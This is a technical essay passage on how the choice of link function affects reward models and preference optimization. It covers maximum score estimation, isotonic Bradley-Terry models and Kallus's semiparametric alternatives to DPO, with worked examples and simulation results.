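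Overfitting can easily produce larger errors than a wrong link. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, it can reduce the loss further by enlarging all its gaps. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves the same for ordered models and limits the growth with a penalty on the cut-points. If a model ranks 80% of new pairs correctly but gives them all gaps of 4, it predicts 98% accuracy, an error of 18 percentage points. Dividing all the gaps by a constant can fix this without changing the link, and WildReward's adjustment does much the same.

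*RewardUQ* used the logistic link throughout and found that a model's size and starting point affected performance most. Differences between training and test data also matter. Bradley-Terry did best after two passes through the training data when tested on MultiPref's own pairs, but after three when tested on RewardBench 2.

The failures on graded answers also seem to come mostly from something other than a bend in the reward scale. Cut-points fitted after training can move to undo any bend, so if that were the main problem, the frozen models should have predicted grades well. Instead, they did worse than a constant guess probably would have. Their gaps seem to be in the wrong order as well as the wrong size, although the fit kept each model's noise scale fixed, which may have hurt the results.

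Zhang and colleagues' results support this, including those from a model they trained to predict annotators' ratings directly, with no link function. Its average reward gap was 1.57 for pairs that annotators agreed on and 1.22 for pairs that divided them, so it too scored disagreement like a fairly strong preference. Noisy labels add to the problem under any link, and even the careful annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference agreed only moderately before filtering.

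The best evidence against logistic utilities comes from outside AI training. Thies and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of options in two datasets of real rankings, one about films and one about politics. The classifiers predicted pairwise choices well, but the predictions became poorly calibrated once the researchers converted them into one strength per option. The conversion assumes both a logistic link and that a single number can describe each option, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these assumptions.

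The choice of link could matter more for estimating how strong near-unanimous preferences are, because a wrong link can distort those estimates even with unlimited data and perfectly calibrated probabilities. None of these experiments changed only the link and compared the resulting reward gaps with grades, prices or response times, so the size of this error in real reward models is unknown.

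## Learning from comparisons without fixing the link

A reward model's loss fixes the link before training starts, as do the soft labels and ordered models that developers use for graded answers. Since the 1970s, econometricians have developed methods that estimate utilities without specifying the link's shape. Most of these methods assume that all pairs share one curve, but the oldest makes a weaker assumption.

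### Maximum score

Charles Manski proposed *maximum score* estimation in 1975 for models like McFadden's, in which utility is a weighted sum of measured attributes. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, explain that the method assumes only that the noise has a median of zero. The better option must therefore be chosen more than half the time, but the noise can have any shape and can differ from one pair to the next. The analyst tries many sets of weights and keeps the set that correctly predicts the most choices.

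Suppose commuters choose between a slow bus and a fast one. The fast bus costs an extra 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 cents per minute saved, and at these prices 90, 70, 55, 40 and 35 out of 100 commuters take it. If a minute is worth 35 cents to them, they should take the fast bus at the first three prices and the slow bus at the other two. This predicts 90 + 70 + 55 + 60 + 65 = 340 of the 500 choices correctly. A value of 25 cents predicts 330 correctly, and a value of 45 cents predicts 320.

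Every value between 30 and 40 cents scores 340, and more votes at the same five prices wouldn't narrow the range. Rosen and Ura (2024), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, note that the conditions for a single answer typically include an attribute that varies continuously and without limit. They propose a test that remains valid when the data determine only a range.

The method recovers the ratio between the weights on time and money, but it doesn't predict how many commuters would take the fast bus at a new price. It also ignores the size of each majority, so its estimates improve slowly with more data. Rosen and Ura recount that its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many choices. A logit model with the right link needs only four times as many.

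A different weakness of the logit model is that its estimates can be biased when the amount of noise varies with an attribute. Manski and Thompson showed this in simulations with 1,000 trials per setting. In one design, the noise grew so quickly with an attribute that, past a certain point, raising the attribute moved choices back towards an even split. The bias depended heavily on how the noise varied and on which attribute values were common. It was close to what the logit model would have with unlimited data, so a larger sample wouldn't have removed it.

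### Fitting a curve of any shape

Cosslett's *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model* (1983) makes the stronger assumption that the noise has the same unknown distribution for every pair. For each candidate set of weights, the analyst finds the rising curve that makes the observed choices most probable. The analyst then picks the set whose curve gives those choices the highest probability. Cosslett proved that with enough data, this method recovers both the weights and the curve.

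A simple algorithm called *pool-adjacent-violators* finds the best curve for given weights. Suppose the weights order five pairs from the smallest utility gap to the largest, and ten people vote on each pair. Wherever the vote share falls from one pair to the next, the algorithm replaces both shares with their average.

| Step | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
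| Observed share | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Pool pairs 2 and 3 | 60% | 75% | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| Pool pairs 2, 3 and 4 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

The shares no longer fall anywhere, so the algorithm stops. Statisticians call the result an *isotonic* fit. Its log-likelihood is −28.3, the highest that any rising curve can give these votes with these weights. If another set of weights ranked the five pairs in the order of their vote shares, no pooling would be needed and the log-likelihood would be −27.8. Cosslett's method would rank those weights higher, but a difference this small is weak evidence.

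An isotonic curve rises in steps, which makes it awkward to work with. *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models* (Klein and Spady, 1993) uses a smooth curve instead. Its method estimates the choice probability at a given gap by averaging the choices people made at similar gaps. It assumes the probability depends on the attributes only through the gap. In large samples, no other method that leaves the link unknown estimates the weights more precisely.

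Estimates are still less precise when the link is unknown. *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-free Estimators* (Cosslett, 1987) measures this loss by comparing the best possible precision with and without knowledge of the link. In simulations by Spady and Klein, the loss was modest. But *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund, 2025) reports that users have found the original method very difficult to implement and unreliable in small samples, and proposes a simpler version.

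### Why three options can fix the scale

The isotonic fit uses only the order of the gaps, so moving the fifth pair from a gap of 5 to a gap of 50 would stretch the curve without changing its fit. A method with a free curve can still measure how much larger one gap is than another if there are at least three options and their utilities vary enough, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C.

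Suppose two analysts fit the same unlimited set of votes perfectly, each with their own utilities and their own rising curve. Both must assign larger gaps to pairs with larger majorities. Some rising function m therefore converts the first analyst's gaps into the second's. If A leads B by x and B leads C by y on the first scale, then A leads C by x + y. The gaps must also add up on the second scale, so

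m(x + y) = m(x) + m(y).

Squaring, for example, fails this test because gaps of 1 and 2 would become 1 and 4, which add to 5, while the total gap of 3 would become 9. If the equation holds for all gaps in a range, the only increasing functions that satisfy it multiply every gap by a constant. The two analysts can therefore disagree only about the unit and the zero point, which comparisons never determine.

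*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies this argument to AI preference data. Its proof requires that for any gap in the range and any small further step, some question has three answers separated by those amounts. With only two answers per question, there are no gaps to add together, and any rising function that treats the two answers symmetrically would work. A few options aren't enough either. In the earlier example with 75, 60 and 80 wins, a free curve allowed B to be anywhere in the lower half of the range between C and A.

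The econometric methods above assume that utility follows a formula with a few unknown weights. Matzkin (1992), in *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing*, showed that binary choices can identify both the utility function and the noise distribution without a fixed formula for either.

### An isotonic Bradley-Terry model

The method in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) first fits players' ratings with the logistic link, then holds them fixed and replaces the link with the best isotonic curve. It can then refit the ratings under the new curve and repeat. No update increases the training error, but refitting the ratings may miss the best solution.

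The curve must treat the two players symmetrically, which often produces exact ties. Suppose the ratings slightly favour A over B, but A has won only 40% of their matches. B then has a slightly negative rating gap and a 60% win rate. The win rate falls as the gap goes from negative to positive, when it should rise, so the algorithm pools the two rates at 50% and the model predicts a tie.

Yamasaki tested the method on simulated tournaments with 25 to 400 players and 1, 5 or 25 matches per pair. The simulations used a Cauchy link, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry model had the wrong curve. The method fitted some of the pairs and predicted the results of the others. Updating the curve once usually gave the best predictions. Further updates kept reducing the error on the training pairs but eventually made predictions for new pairs worse, so Yamasaki used cross-validation to decide when to stop.

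The isotonic model often predicted better when data were either plentiful or very scarce. To find out why, Yamasaki repeated the simulations with a logistic link. The improvement with plentiful data disappeared, which suggests that it came from correcting the link. The improvement with scarce data remained, so it must have another cause. With few matches, the ordinary model gives some players extreme ratings, and the isotonic curve flattens the resulting predictions. A penalty on extreme ratings might do the same without changing the link.

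The method also ranked players better under both links. With 25 players, 25 matches per pair and 90% of pairs used for training, the rank correlation between predictions and new results rose from 0.783 to 0.796 when the true link was Cauchy and from 0.803 to 0.815 when it was logistic. Since the gain was about the same for both links, it probably comes from declaring ties between players who are hard to separate.

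Yamasaki then used results from football's Premier League, Major League Baseball (MLB) and the men's tennis tour (ATP). The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted win rates for new pairs, first for the ordinary model and then for the isotonic one.

| Share of pairs used for training | Premier League | MLB | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.219, 0.213 | 0.141, 0.136 | 0.427, 0.414 |
| 30% | 0.134, 0.131 | 0.077, 0.077 | 0.402, 0.340 |
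| 70% | 0.093, 0.094 | 0.065, 0.066 | 0.267, 0.263 |
| 90% | 0.088, 0.089 | 0.064, 0.064 | 0.254, 0.253 |

In football and baseball, the isotonic model clearly helped only with 10% of the pairs, and the simulations suggest that the link doesn't explain that improvement. With most of the pairs, it did slightly worse. These results give no sign that the logistic link is wrong for either sport, though a single season may be too little data to tell.

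Yamasaki suggests that the wider improvement in tennis may come from correcting the link. But the 457 players had met only about 11 opponents each, so overfitting could explain it just as well. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have an error of at most 0.25. Neither model's average error on the tennis data was below 0.25, even with 90% of the pairs.

An isotonic curve can also reach 0% or 100%. If a player wins after the model gave them a 0% chance, the logarithmic loss that reward models use becomes infinite. Yamasaki therefore measured squared error, and considers the method unsuitable for predicting win rates under logarithmic loss.

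### Training a policy with an unknown link

Kallus applies the same ideas to DPO, which treats the reward gap between two answers as β times the change in their log-odds since training began. If votes depend on the reward gap through some unknown curve, they depend on the change in log-odds through the same curve, stretched by β. Econometricians call this a *single-index model*, because the votes on each pair depend on only one number. Kallus lets the data determine the curve, whereas DPO assumes it is logistic.

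Votes still can't determine the unit of reward. Kallus therefore limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, and rescales the trained policy's changes in log-odds until it reaches that limit. His guarantees also assume that the network can represent the best policy within the limit.

He proposes three ways to train the policy:

- *Profiled* training follows Cosslett. It alternates between fitting an isotonic curve to the votes and adjusting the policy under that curve.
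- *Orthogonalized* training follows Spady and Klein and averages votes at similar gaps. Small errors in the estimated curve have little effect on the policy. But the curve doesn't have to rise, so a policy that prefers all the worse answers can fit equally well. Kallus checks for this afterwards and reverses the policy if necessary.
- *Ranking* doesn't estimate a curve. Suppose the policy favours A over B by 3 and C over D by 1, and people agree with it on only one of the two pairs. Training rewards the policy if they agree on A over B, the pair where it has the stronger preference, and penalises it if they agree on C over D instead.

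In the first experiment, each question was a list of 20 random numbers with ten possible answers, and a randomly chosen neural network determined the true rewards. Kallus trained small networks on 1,000 simulated comparisons and repeated this 1,000 times. The true link was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted to the right by s and the other to the left:

P(A over B) = ½σ(4(gap − s)) + ½σ(4(gap + s)).

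When s is 0, this is an ordinary logistic link. When s is 1.5, the curve is almost flat in the middle, much like the semiorder with coin tosses. A gap of 1 then produces a 56% majority instead of 98%, and a gap of 2 produces 94%.

All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As s increased, DPO's policies achieved less reward for the same KL budget. Ranking also got worse, though somewhat less so when s was small. Kallus attributes its decline to the practical version's use of a smooth logistic penalty in place of a count of correctly ranked pairs. Profiled training was less effective overall, but its results barely changed with s. Orthogonalized training did best at every value of s.

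Part of DPO's decline comes from less informative votes rather than from assuming the wrong curve. When s is large, people choose almost at random between answers with similar rewards. But the other methods trained on equally uninformative votes, and orthogonalized training still found better policies. This is good evidence that a badly wrong link can harm a policy. It is weaker evidence about the choice between logistic and probit, because neither has a flat section in the middle.

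In the second experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and a public reward model from the Skywork series scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the true rewards and simulated votes from them, using a less steep version of the same link. For example, with s at 1.5, a gap of 0.5 produces a 57% majority instead of 62%.

On average over four runs, the results followed the same pattern. The methods performed similarly when the link was logistic, and DPO fell behind as the link moved away from it. This time ranking was the most stable of the new methods, while profiled and orthogonalized training gave noisier results. Both also needed 5% of the logistic curve mixed in, because a flat curve gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the policy.

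Kallus says the experiment is too small for more than a qualitative reading. Each run updated the policy only 25 times, using 400 comparisons in total, and he evaluated the policies on 64 prompts from the training set. Since the votes were simulated, the experiment also can't show whether real annotators' choices depart from the logistic link enough to matter.

Leaving the link free can also require much more data. For one class of complex policies, Kallus's guarantees imply that halving the error takes about 16 times as many comparisons with orthogonalized training and about 4,000 times as many with ranking. These are worst-case figures for idealised versions of the methods, and ranking did better in the language-model test than the figures suggest.

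### When one curve isn't enough

Kallus's three methods assume that the same curve applies to every question and annotator. If long essays are noisier to compare than short answers, a freely fitted curve still treats equal utility gaps as unequal, as the logistic link did earlier, even with unlimited votes.

Maximum score still works under this kind of noise, because the better option still wins a majority in every pair. But with a flexible model such as a neural network, it recovers only which answer is better. Kallus points out that any rewards that order each pair correctly fit equally well. In the bus example, the method could price a minute only because it assumed that utility was a weighted sum of time and money.

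His ranking method learns more because it compares gaps across different pairs. These comparisons are informative only if a larger majority always means a larger gap, which is false when the noise varies. If a developer uses maximum score to avoid this assumption, the resulting rewards suit best-of-n sampling but not training with a KL penalty.
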